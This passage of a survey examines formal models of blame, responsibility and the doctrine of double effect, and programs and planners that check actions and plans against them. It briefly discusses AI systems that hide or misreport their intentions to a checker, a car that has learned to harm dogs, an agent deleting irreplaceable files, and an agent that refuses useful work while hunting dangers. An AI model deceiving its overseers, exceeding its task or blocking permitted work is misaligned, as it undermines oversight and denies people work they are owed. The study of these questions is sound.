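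| Sixth | Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The sixth member did nothing to defeat the bill, but she gets some blame because she could have joined in pressuring the others. Her score is lower because the bill was more likely to pass with her vote, so the group had less to gain by acting. The law also considers whether someone broke a norm, which Friedenberg and Halpern leave for later work.

### Blame among learning agents

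Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider agents that cooperate over many steps to earn a shared reward. The blame to be divided is the amount by which their expected reward falls short of the reward under the best joint policy.

Suppose two robots both fail to push a door, and the shortfall is 10. One simple method blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. If the door needed both robots, neither could have improved anything alone, so both get 0. If either robot could have opened it alone, both get 10, for a total of twice the shortfall. The Shapley value gives each robot 5 in both cases. But Triantafyllou and colleagues show that with the Shapley value, an agent can get more blame after switching to a policy that earns the group more, which is a bad incentive for a learner.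 They propose a method that avoids this problem but leaves some of the shortfall unassigned. They also require that uncertainty about the agents' policies never increase anyone's blame. They name this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who said it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

These degrees of blameworthiness measure blame from the best policy, so an agent that breaks something worth 10 causes the same shortfall as an agent that fails to save something worth 10.

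With software agents, it may not even be clear who belongs in the group. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that set off one another's behaviour, spreading responsibility across owners, users and designers. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes giving each party that helped deploy an agent a weight between 0 and 1, based on the party's causal contribution and what it could reasonably have foreseen, and assigning the remainder to an institution. If omissions count as contributions, a party that failed to stop a harm could get as much weight as one that started it.

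### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised a well-known case in which someone seems responsible for a result he could not have avoided. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Jones does not poison Smith's drink, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink of his own accord, and Smith dies.

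Jones's act is an actual cause of Smith's death, because we can hold fixed that Black did not intervene. His blameworthiness depends on what he believed. If he had never heard of Black, he scores 1. If he thought there was a 30% chance that Black would get him to shoot Smith, he scores 0.7. If he was certain of it, he scores 0, although he intended to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend this by comparing Jones to a voter whose candidate the army will install whatever the result of the vote. They add that nobody could really be certain of the army's success.

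Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds the result unacceptable. In a highly trained firing squad with live bullets, each member may be certain that the others will hit the prisoner, so each scores 0 and nobody counts as responsible for the death. Identical software agents might often be in this position, because each could predict what the others would do.

Beckers's definition of responsibility requires that the act caused the outcome and that the agent could have expected to do better. The second condition holds if an alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. Each member of the firing squad meets this condition by shooting. Responsibility also requires control, and Beckers counts an AI system as controlling any action that results from its program running correctly.

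The order of the two comparisons matters. In one of Beckers's examples, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on, and an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first. If the assassin turns on the second, the explosion is certain, but he causes it only if his partner leaves the first off, which has a 40% chance. If he leaves the second off, the wiring activates an extra detonator whenever the first is on, so there is a 60% chance that he counts as a cause. An agent that only tried to avoid causing the explosion would therefore turn on the second switch and make the explosion certain.

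Beckers also replaces Halpern's test of actual cause. Suppose a gang leader orders his obedient followers to shoot a victim along with him, and any one bullet would kill. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only the leader is a cause, because nobody would have fired without his order and a single follower's refusal would have changed nothing. On Beckers's test, each follower's shot is also a cause.

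Beckers calculates the degree of blameworthiness by adding the increase in the outcome's probability to α times the increase in the probability that the agent causes it, where α is a weight the user chooses. In the table, rescue requires no sacrifice and is certain to work, and the assassin Sassan knows that his backup, Baxter, will shoot if Sassan does not.

| Measure | Holds the stranger under | Stands by | Sassan shoots | Sassan holds back and Baxter shoots |
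|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, compared only with doing nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beckers | 1 + α | 1 + α | α | 0 |

Beckers's definition distinguishes killing from letting someone else kill when the victim will die either way, but it does not distinguish between the two men in the drowning case, where the choice determines whether anyone dies. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame and leaves costs, harm and possibly intention to a later definition of blame.

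### Making it happen and letting it happen

De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, use two kinds of responsibility, active and passive, which they describe as making something happen and merely letting it happen. Active responsibility applies the "sees to it that" operator to whole strategies, so the agent's strategy must guarantee the outcome. An agent is passively responsible if the outcome occurred and another strategy would have prevented it, given what the environment did.

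The paper's example is a robot that looks after a plant on a day when it may rain. If the robot never waters the plant and it doesn't rain, the robot is passively responsible for the plant's death. But if rain were impossible, never watering would guarantee the death, and the robot would be actively responsible even though it did nothing.

De Giacomo and colleagues also define an inexcusable kind of passive responsibility, which applies when an agent could have chosen a better strategy without knowing what the environment would do. Suppose the plant needs water exactly once, and the robot waters it in the morning before it rains in the evening. Not watering would have worked that day, but it would have failed if the day had stayed dry, so the robot has an excuse.

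They prove that an agent can always find a strategy that carries no risk of inexcusable responsibility, although checking a strategy takes extremely long in the worst case. They consider inexcusable responsibility the most useful of their notions, and argue that an agent that evaluates strategies by it never needs to consider the other two. A program that followed this advice would avoid both killing the plant and letting it die for the same reason, that a better strategy was available.

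## Logic programs and theorem provers that apply double effect

A degree of blameworthiness does not determine whether an agent may act. To answer that question, several groups of computer scientists have written programs that check an action against the conditions of double effect. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) stated the conditions in a logic that also represents an agent's beliefs and intentions, and used a theorem prover to check whether an action meets them.

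### Events, obligations and intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, extends the event calculus, a standard way to describe change. The event calculus uses fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as "the trolley is on track 1". It also has rules about which events start or end them. A program can use these to work out where the trolley will be at each moment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends, and for what it ought to do in a given situation.

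BDI logics have similar operators but usually define them with possible worlds, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define each operator by the inferences it allows. Under one rule, an agent intends to do something if it believes that it is in a certain situation and correctly believes that it ought to do that thing in that situation. Other rules make the agent know and believe whatever follows from what it knows and believes, but they list no such rule for intention. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt therefore does not automatically intend the pain.

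The operators also prevent a program from wrongly replacing one description of a person with another inside a statement about what an agent knows or intends. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive a contradiction. The same kind of replacement would turn a plan to kill the first mammal in the magnate's zoo into an intention to kill the zookeeper, if the zookeeper is that mammal. The theorem prover ShadowProver blocks such replacements by treating each statement about a state of mind as a single unit when it calls an ordinary prover.

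### The conditions

An action passes if it meets these conditions up to a chosen time, the horizon *H*:

1. The agent's rules do not forbid the action.
2. Its net good is greater than a threshold γ. In symbols, Σ (Σ μ(*f*, *y*) − Σ μ(*g*, *y*)) > γ, where μ gives the utility of a fluent at a time, *f* ranges over the fluents the action starts, *g* over those it ends, and *y* over the times up to *H*.
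3. The agent intends at least one good effect, and the second condition would still hold without the good effects that it does not intend.
4. The program cannot prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
5. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

The third condition counts only the good that the agent intends. If an action kills one person and saves two, but the agent intends to save only one of them, the intended good only balances the death, so the action fails the condition.

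The second condition adds up a fluent's utility at every moment up to the horizon, so a longer horizon makes a fixed threshold easier to reach. With a threshold of 0.5, an action whose net good is 0.1 per moment fails if the horizon is five moments away and passes if it is six. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine, but this is true only of the conditions on intentions and means, which the program must then check at more moments.

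Their versions of the switch and footbridge cases have two people on the main track instead of five, and a third person whom the action kills. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Counting each death once, each action scores 2 − 1 = 1. The modeller states that the agent ought to save the two, so the program derives that the agent intends to save them. Nothing implies that the agent intends the third person's death, and no rule forbids pushing people, so both actions meet the first four conditions.

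### Deleting everyone involved in the harm

To decide whether a bad effect is a means to a later good one, the program deletes every statement that mentions an entity involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means. (The printed formula has the deletion the wrong way round. Taken literally, it keeps the statements about those entities and removes all the others, but the accompanying text describes the test as above.)

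In the switch case, the program deletes every statement about the third person. The trolley still turns onto the side track and the two still live, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, this also deletes the statement about pushing him. Without it, the trolley continues and kills the two, so his death is a means and the push fails the fifth condition.

Simulating each case, with or without the action, took about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. Checking the conditions on prohibitions and intentions took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. Testing whether the harm was a means took 0.49 seconds for the switch case and 0.055 seconds for the footbridge case.

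The test resembles Thomson's check of whether the plan would still work if the one person vanished, and like hers it rules out turning the trolley in the loop case. It avoids the closeness problem on the footbridge, because deleting the man removes his body along with his death. But it fails when the victim is an obstacle. Foot's trapped explorers want to blow up the man who is blocking the exit. If we delete every statement about him, the exit is clear and the explorers still get out, so his death counts as a side effect. The test gives the same result when Louis murders Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Only a record that the killers intend the death would rule out these killings.

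Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first cut. They note that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an entity. Hitting a window with a bat and the window's breaking both involve the window, so the test deletes the window as well as the bat. This matters whenever the person who benefits is also harmed. For example, a dental patient feels pain before the dentist finishes her filling. Deleting every statement about her also deletes the filling, so the pain counts as a means and the program forbids the treatment.

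The answer can also depend on how the modeller divides facts into statements. Suppose a single statement records both that the third person is on the side track and that the switch leads there. Deleting it disconnects the switch from the side track, so the trolley kills the two people and the death in the switch case counts as a means. If the modeller recorded these facts in separate statements, the death would not count as a means.

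### Wishing the situation were different

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal version of the doctrine also requires that the agent would rather not be in the situation and not have to act. They left this condition out of the first program because it is counterfactual. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) then split it into two requirements. The agent must desire a different situation, in which it has an action with no bad effects, and must believe that it would not do the harmful act there.

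They count "if φ were true, ψ would be true" as proved if some subset of the background statements is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. This definition is permissive because different subsets can support conflicting conclusions. Suppose Ann is French and Bo is Italian, and we ask what would follow if they were compatriots. The definition accepts both that Bo would be French, which follows if we keep Ann's nationality, and that he would be Italian, which follows if we keep his.

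Proving the desire took about 0.8 seconds, and proving the belief took about 8.4 seconds. In the worst case, the program must search every subset of the background statements, or 32,768 subsets for 15 statements. The proofs also rely on general axioms, such as the axiom that agents outside a dilemma choose actions with only good effects. The murderer at the switch would therefore pass too, unless someone wrote different axioms for him.

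### Following the chain of events

In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia aim to move the moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver returns each set of conclusions that satisfies them.

Their version of the event calculus has actions, which the agent chooses, and automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold. The trolley running along the track and hitting someone are both automatic events. An event causes the fluents it starts, and those fluents cause the automatic events that need them. One event prevents another if it ends a fluent the other needed, the other's remaining preconditions held, and the other does not happen. An event is undesirable if it ends something to which a person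 has a right, such as being alive.

Berreby and colleagues' program marks an action as impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that causes a desirable event or prevents another undesirable one. Two further rules cover actions that prevent a desirable event. Pushing the man leads to a crash that kills him and stops the trolley, which prevents the crash into the five, so the push is impermissible. Throwing the switch prevents the crash into the five directly, and the crash on the side track prevents nothing. Given both actions in one scene, the solver returns throwing the switch as the only permissible choice.

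The solver must choose exactly one of the two actions, and doing nothing is not an option. If the five were on the side track and the one on the main track, the rules would reject the switch because it kills more people than it saves. They would still reject the push, so the solver would return no answer. The weighing rule rejects an action only if it harms more people than it benefits. With five people on each track, it therefore permits turning the trolley, which Kamm thinks is clearly wrong and which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold forbids.

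Berreby and colleagues equate intending a harm with using it as a means, so their program needs no record of intentions. However, it doesn't account for harms the agent wants for their own sake. A murderer and a rescuer who throw the switch set off the same events, so the program permits both acts. The program also depends on the modeller representing the crash as one event that both kills the man and stops the trolley. If the impact and the death were separate events, the impact would end no right and the death would prevent nothing, so the program would permit the push.

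### Asking whether the goal would have failed

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote an earlier program for the same cases, and Berreby and colleagues objected that each killing in it was labelled by hand. One rule in effect classifies pushing a human to stop the trolley as an intentional killing, and another forbids intentional killings. The description of the footbridge case therefore already contains the answer, and each new case needs its own program.

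*Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, by Saptawijaya and Pereira, describes a later system, QUALM, that replaces the labels with a general counterfactual test. A harm counts as a means if the goal would not have been achieved without it. The program works out which action explains what happened, intervenes to make the harm false, and checks whether the goal still follows. Because this removes the harm and not the victim, it can give the right answer about the explorers. If they had not blown the man up, he would still be blocking the exit.

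The verdict depends on what the agent believes. In one of Saptawijaya and Pereira's examples, fog hides the far end of the side track, and the agent turns the trolley believing that the track is straight. Given that belief, hitting the man is a side effect. When the fog lifts, the agent learns that the track loops back towards the five. The counterfactual becomes true, so hitting the man now counts as a means, and double effect no longer permits turning the trolley. The agent can still defend its choice by what it believed at the time.

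QUALM also applies the doctrine of triple effect, which Kamm proposed to permit turning the trolley in the loop case. Kamm distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occur from acting *because* it will occur. On her view, the passer-by may turn the trolley because it will hit the man and stop, provided he does not turn it in order to hit him. Saptawijaya and Pereira test for this difference by checking whether the agent took a further step to put the victim in the trolley's path. If the loop is empty and the agent pushes a man onto it, both double and triple effect forbid the plan.

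In their most revealing example, a heavy cart stands on a bridge over the looping track. The agent turns the trolley and pushes the cart onto the track to stop it, then learns that a fat man was inside. They argue that double effect forbids this, because the five would have died if the trolley had not hit him, and that triple effect permits it, because the agent pushed the cart and not the man. But under the rules they print, the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself, so the five would have lived anyway and double effect also permits the action. If the cart were too light without him, an agent who knew he was inside and pushed the cart for the sake of his weight would still pass the test for triple effect, because it pushed the cart and not the man.

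Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect more simply, as allowing a harmful means when the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. This amounts to dropping their fifth condition. Pushing someone off the footbridge would then be permissible, because their two trolley cases differ only in that condition.

### Causal models with listed intentions

Martin Mose Bentzen's *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016) combined causal models with ideas from the logic of agency to express double effect as a formula that, if true, makes an action permissible. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), he represented an agent's intentions as sets of consequences. He argued that double effect suits robots in disasters and wars, while most civilian robots should follow a stricter rule against making anyone worse off.

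*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA, a software library that applies the principle of double effect. The modeller lists the actions, their consequences, a utility for each, and what the agent intends by each action. HERA treats a bad consequence as a means if forcing it to be false would also make a good consequence false. In the switch case of the trolley problem, the modeller writes that the agent intends the five not to die. The workman's death is a side effect by this test, so HERA permits throwing the switch. The paper is inconsistent about leaving the switch alone. The text lists this as permitted too, but the table marks the principle as not applicable.

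In another case, HERA forbids a care robot's lie. The robot tells an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises, and he does so and becomes healthier. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his better health a utility of 5, but he would not exercise without the false belief, so the belief is a means to his better health.

The 2017 paper does not include a verdict on the footbridge case. Its closest case is an overloaded boat that will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea. HERA permits this, and Lindner and colleagues explain that he would die either way, so throwing him out is not a but-for cause of his death. But HERA would permit it even if he could have survived the sinking. If his death were set to false in the model, the boat would still be lighter and the others would still live, so his death would not be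 a means. HERA would permit the footbridge push for the same reason if the model had pushing as the action and the man's death as a separate consequence. Lindner and Nebel's later planning model, which uses the single value *deadOnTrack*, forbids the push.

| Program | When is a harm a means? | Where do the intentions come from? | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | The good effect no longer follows without the people harmed | An obligation the modeller states | Permits | Forbids |
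| Berreby and colleagues | The harmful event itself brings about the good or prevents another harm | Any harm used as a means counts as intended | Permits | Forbids |
| Saptawijaya and Pereira | The goal would have failed without the harm | A goal the modeller states | Permits | Forbids |
| HERA | A good consequence would have failed without the harm | A list for each action | Permits | No verdict in 2017 |

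### Later programs

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, added omissions to their programs. An omission occurs when an agent could perform an action but does not, and its effects are the opposite of the action's. If a rescue would end the stranger's danger, omitting it keeps him in danger. Both men in the drowning case therefore cause the death, but one chain starts with an omission and the other with an action, so a program can tell them apart. As with the two ventilators, the result depends on how the modeler wrote the list of actions. The problem of the Queen also returns, because her omission causes the plant's death if the model includes watering it among her possible actions.

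The 2018 version distinguishes causing from enabling. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables it. Separate checks determine whether the outcome would have happened anyway and whether anything else could have led to it. Sassan's shot would count as a cause of Victim's death, and one of these checks would show that Victim would have died without it. An ethical rule can then use either fact. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) continues this work by defining actual cause and implementing the definition in answer set programming.

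The field remained small. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and listed three frameworks that apply double effect and seven that apply utilitarianism. The three were Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program, Lindner and Nebel's planner, and Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, which handles several ethical theories. The list omits Saptawijaya and Pereira's work.

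### What the modeller supplies

All these programs need someone to decide in advance what is good and bad and which acts are prohibited. The prohibitions alone can settle a case. If Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had added a rule against pushing people, the footbridge push would have failed the first condition whether or not the man's death was a means.

Their modeller also supplies the obligation to save the two people. They would have preferred the agent to derive it from more basic premises, but they note that participants in trolley experiments also receive the goal as an instruction. The program infers intentions only from obligations, so it counts an agent as intending a harm only if the modeller adds that intention or a duty to bring the harm about. The condition against intending bad effects therefore doesn't affect the verdict in either trolley case. HERA could distinguish the murderer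 at the switch from the rescuer, but only because the modeller would write a different list of intentions for each.

Facts about the world also need to be modelled carefully. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* gives the example of a decision about a vaccine to which part of the population is allergic. The ethical question changes if most of the allergic people belong to one sex or ethnic group, and a program can take that into account only if the model includes it.

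### Systems that do not show their intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to check systems that other people have built, including neural networks. They argue that this requires access to the system's intentions. In their example, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and options, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each car must hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. Double effect permits this for the ordinary car but not for the other, though an observer would see no difference.

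They add that utilities do not reveal intentions, since most people would value winning a million dollars but do not intend to because they know it is out of reach. This example shows that utilities alone are not enough, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also uses the agent's beliefs about what its actions will do. Their definition can separate the two cars if the cars' utilities differ, as they presumably would if one car likes killing dogs.

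Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore set a minimum, which they call the gray-box requirement: the system must show what it intends and what its rules prohibit. A planner with an explicit goal comes close to meeting it, because the goal shows what the planner intends. A system trained only to maximize reward does not, so they suggest giving it explicit goal states too. They think it is impossible to verify a system that shows only its inputs and outputs. Such a system could describe its intentions in words, but the checker would have to trust that the description was honest. The same is true of the plans written by agents built on language models.

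An outside program with a good model of the world could still apply the conditions on net good and on means, since neither refers to the agent's mind. It would catch an agent that pushes someone in front of a trolley, but not a car that hits dogs as an end in itself. Behavioural tests like those of Ward and colleagues might reveal some of the agent's intentions, but any bad intentions they missed would not count against it, because an agent violates the fourth condition only if the program can prove a bad intention. A cautious designer could instead require proof that the agent does not intend the harm. A system whose intentions nobody can read would then fail whenever every option, including doing nothing, does some harm.

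## Checking whole plans for harm and double effect

Most programs that apply double effect judge a single choice, such as whether to throw a switch. A planner may combine dozens of actions, and judging each one separately can give the wrong answer. Lindner and colleagues point out that a utilitarian rule applied to each action would forbid any action that temporarily lowers utility, even if a much better outcome depends on it. Separate judgements can also miss harm that results from a combination of actions. Unlocking a medicine cabinet hurts nobody, and neither does letting a toddler into the room, but a plan that does both might lead to the toddler being poisoned.

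Lindner and colleagues therefore judge the plan as a whole by rerunning it with parts removed. To test whether a harm depended on certain actions, the program can replace them with an empty action, which does nothing. To test whether the goal depended on an effect, it can keep the actions and delete that effect. Automatic events, such as the trolley's movement, still happen on schedule. If a removal makes a later step impossible, the program skips that step and continues.

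### Six principles for plans

The modeller gives each action and each fact a utility, and a fact is bad if its utility is negative. A plan's total utility is the sum over the facts in its final state. A plan is permissible according to:

- *deontology*, if none of its actions has a negative utility;
- *utilitarianism*, if the agent could not have reached a state with a higher total;
- *do-no-harm*, if every bad fact in the final state would still hold there whichever actions the program skipped;
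- *the Asimovian principle*, if no alternative plan would have avoided any of those bad facts;
- *do-no-instrumental-harm*, if no bad fact in the final state is a means to part of the goal, where a fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would make that part of the goal fail;
- *double effect*, if the plan satisfies deontology and do-no-instrumental-harm, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the total utility is above zero.

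The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm.

In both trolley cases, acting has a total utility of 4 and doing nothing has −4. Pulling the lever has a utility of 0 in itself, and pushing the man has −1.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, in either case |
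|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Utilitarianism | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Do-no-harm | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Asimovian | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Double effect | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

Lindner and colleagues do not discuss whether double effect permits doing nothing, but doing nothing has a total of −4, which fails the last condition. Taken literally, their version of the doctrine therefore leaves the agent on the footbridge with no permissible option, whereas the traditional doctrine would let him stand back.

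Do-no-harm distinguishes doing harm from allowing it because it compares a plan only with versions of itself that contain fewer actions. The empty plan always passes because it has no actions to remove. The Asimovian principle compares a plan with anything else the agent could have done. In the drowning case, the man who holds the stranger underwater fails both tests, while the bystander who could have rescued the stranger passes do-no-harm but fails the Asimovian test. The Asimovian principle also tests each harm separately, without weighing harms against each other, so it forbids every option in both trolley cases.

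### Why the program must try every subset

Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The light in the room is a means to seeing it. But if the program deletes this effect from only one of the two actions, the other still lights the room. The program has to delete the effect from both actions to leave the object in the dark.

Always deleting every occurrence of an effect does not work either. Suppose a light is on, the goal is for it to be on at the end, and the robot presses a toggle switch twice. Deleting both presses leaves the light on, but deleting only one leaves it off.

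| Effects deleted | Lamp and candle | Toggle switch pressed twice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Object visible | Light on |
| First only | Object visible | Light off |
| Second only | Object visible | Light off |
| Both | Object not visible | Light on |

Lindner and colleagues therefore try deleting each subset, and count the effect as a means if any deletion makes the goal fail. The result for the toggle switch is debatable, since the light would have been on if the robot had never touched the switch.

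Do-no-harm requires checking subsets of a plan's actions for a different reason. Suppose a robot bandages a bleeding man and then tears the bandage off. He would also be bleeding if the robot had done nothing, so we find the harm only by comparing the plan with one that omits just the second action. The same check catches an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back to break, a behavior that a penalty with an inaction baseline encourages.

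The test for means deletes only one kind of fact at a time, so it can miss harms that serve as means. Suppose the agent pushes two heavy men off the footbridge, either of whom could stop the trolley alone. If we delete one man's fall, the other man still stops the trolley. Neither death counts as a means, so do-no-instrumental-harm permits pushing both men even though it forbids pushing just one. Deleting several harms together would fix this.

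An earlier test by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had the opposite fault. It treated one effect as a means to another if one action needed the first effect and a later action produced the second. In the 2018 version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues apply the test to a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob followed by Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice is served afterwards, so the test counts Bob's wanting tea as a means to Alice's having it.

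### How long the checks take

Checking deontology is easy, because the program only has to look up the utility of each action. Checking do-no-harm is harder, because the program has to consider subsets of the plan's actions, and a plan of *n* actions has 2ⁿ of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm or double effect is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a single subset that shows the plan is impermissible. To show that a plan is permissible, the program has to rule out all the subsets, and no known method does this quickly in every case. "Complete" means that a fast method for any of these checks would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

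The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Lindner and colleagues build a plan with one action for each variable. Performing the action makes the variable true, and skipping it leaves the variable false. Further actions record which clauses hold, and the harm disappears only if every clause holds. A program that could check such plans for harm could therefore also solve 3-SAT.

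Checking utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to be harder than those in co-NP. Both principles depend on what else the agent could have achieved, so checking a plan is as hard as planning. By these results, a machine can check whether its plan does harm more easily than whether it allows harm. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives similar estimates for a consequentialist choosing among *n* actions whose effects may depend on one another. Comparing plans of at most two actions takes about *n*² steps, while an exact comparison of plans of any length takes about 2ⁿ.

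Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave another reason to expect exponential checking times. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a constant above zero. Because Lindner and colleagues' construction uses one action per variable and one per clause, the hypothesis implied that checking times grow exponentially with the length of the plan. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model found independently.

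The checks are still co-NP-complete, since that result never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithm also doesn't automatically speed them up. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity, that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A plan check might have the same difficulty, since the formula would have to describe the world after every step. In practice the algorithm changes nothing yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

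Short plans are still manageable. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) modified a standard planner to look for plans that satisfy do-no-harm, and tested several versions on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a grid. In one puzzle, the shortest solution took 5 steps and killed a cat, while the permissible one took 22. Three versions found the permissible plan in under a second, because its final state contained no harm and so needed no check. Benninger then added a train crash that the player could not prevent. To show that the player had not caused it, the program had to check all 2²² = 4,194,304 subsets of the plan's steps. Two versions took 12 to 14 minutes, and the other three had not finished after an hour. When a plan did cause a harm, the program usually detected this quickly by trying the empty plan first.

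### Testing the definitions

The ban on pushing depends on how the modeller represents the push and the man's death. If the modeller gives *push* a utility of 0 instead of −1 and uses separate variables for where the man is and whether he is alive, the push passes all five conditions. Lindner and colleagues deliberately allow an action to be neutral even if all its effects are bad, and leave the modeller to avoid this.

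Whether a plan meets the requirement that total utility be above zero depends on where the modeller sets zero. If a survivor counts as 0 instead of 1, pulling the lever scores −1 and fails, although it still saves four more people than it kills. Adding people who are in no danger can make a harmful plan pass. If one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, pulling the lever scores 1 − 5 = −4 and fails. If the model also includes ten people safe at home, each worth 1, pulling the lever scores 6 and passes. Comparing the plan's total with that of the empty plan would avoid both problems.

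All the tests for harm evaluate only the final state, so temporary harm doesn't count. A robot could twist someone's arm until he revealed a password and still pass do-no-instrumental-harm if the pain had stopped by the end. The modeller can prevent this by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

Backup killers are a problem here too. If Baxter's shot is an automatic event in the model, Victim dies no matter which of Sassan's actions the program skips, so the do-no-harm principle permits Sassan to shoot.

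Skipping an action can also prevent harm by accident. In another of Benninger's puzzles, a crate stands on a railway track and a train will hit it unless someone moves it. The player walks two squares to the right, past the crate, and pushes a different crate up onto its goal. If the program skips the first step, the player ends up one square short and pushes the crate on the track out of the train's way. The definition therefore counts the original plan as causing the crash, although the player seems only to have allowed it. The result also depends on how the modeller describes the actions. If the modeller ties each action to exact squares, skipping the first step makes the later ones impossible, and the plan passes.

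Lindner and colleagues' definition deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, but the man in the loop case dies through the trolley's movement, which is an automatic event. Under a literal reading, his death could therefore never count as a means. A preliminary definition in the 2018 version also covered the effects of automatic events, which would avoid this problem.

### An earlier planner that compares with the starting state

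Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had already built protection against harm into a planner. In one of their examples, a user asks a software agent to free disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files. A *dont-disturb* constraint requires any protected condition that is true at the start to remain true after every action. A *restore* constraint requires only that the condition be true again at the end. A *dont-disturb* constraint overrides the user's goal, and the goal overrides a *restore* constraint.

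Suppose the user forbids the agent to delete files without a backup, and the agent considers deleting a paper to free space. The planner has four possible responses:

1. Go ahead if the effect was already true at the start.
2. If the effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false.
3. Take another step so that the effect no longer breaks the constraint. Here the agent could back the paper up first.
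4. Reject the action and look for another way to free space.

The first two do not apply to the paper, so the agent must back it up or leave it alone.

Each test takes only polynomial time, because the planner compares an action's effects with the starting state without considering subsets. Weld and Etzioni could use this comparison because they assumed that only the agent changes the world. When trolleys move by themselves, the starting state is a poor baseline, because comparing against it would make a passer-by who merely waited responsible for five deaths.

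The constraints disagree with Lindner and colleagues' principles about some simple plans, even when nothing else changes.

| Plan | *Dont-disturb* | *Restore* | Do-no-harm | Asimovian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injure someone, then heal the injury | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Heal an existing injury, then inflict it again | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Leave a treatable injury alone | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

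Weld and Etzioni left the second half of Asimov's law, harm through inaction, largely open. They suggested that a constraint could name the people whose actions it covers, whether one person or everyone, so that an agent would also try to stop them from violating it. But they expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying, and they worried that it might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. The same worry applies to the Asimovian principle, because it makes the agent answerable for every harm that one of its available plans could have avoided.

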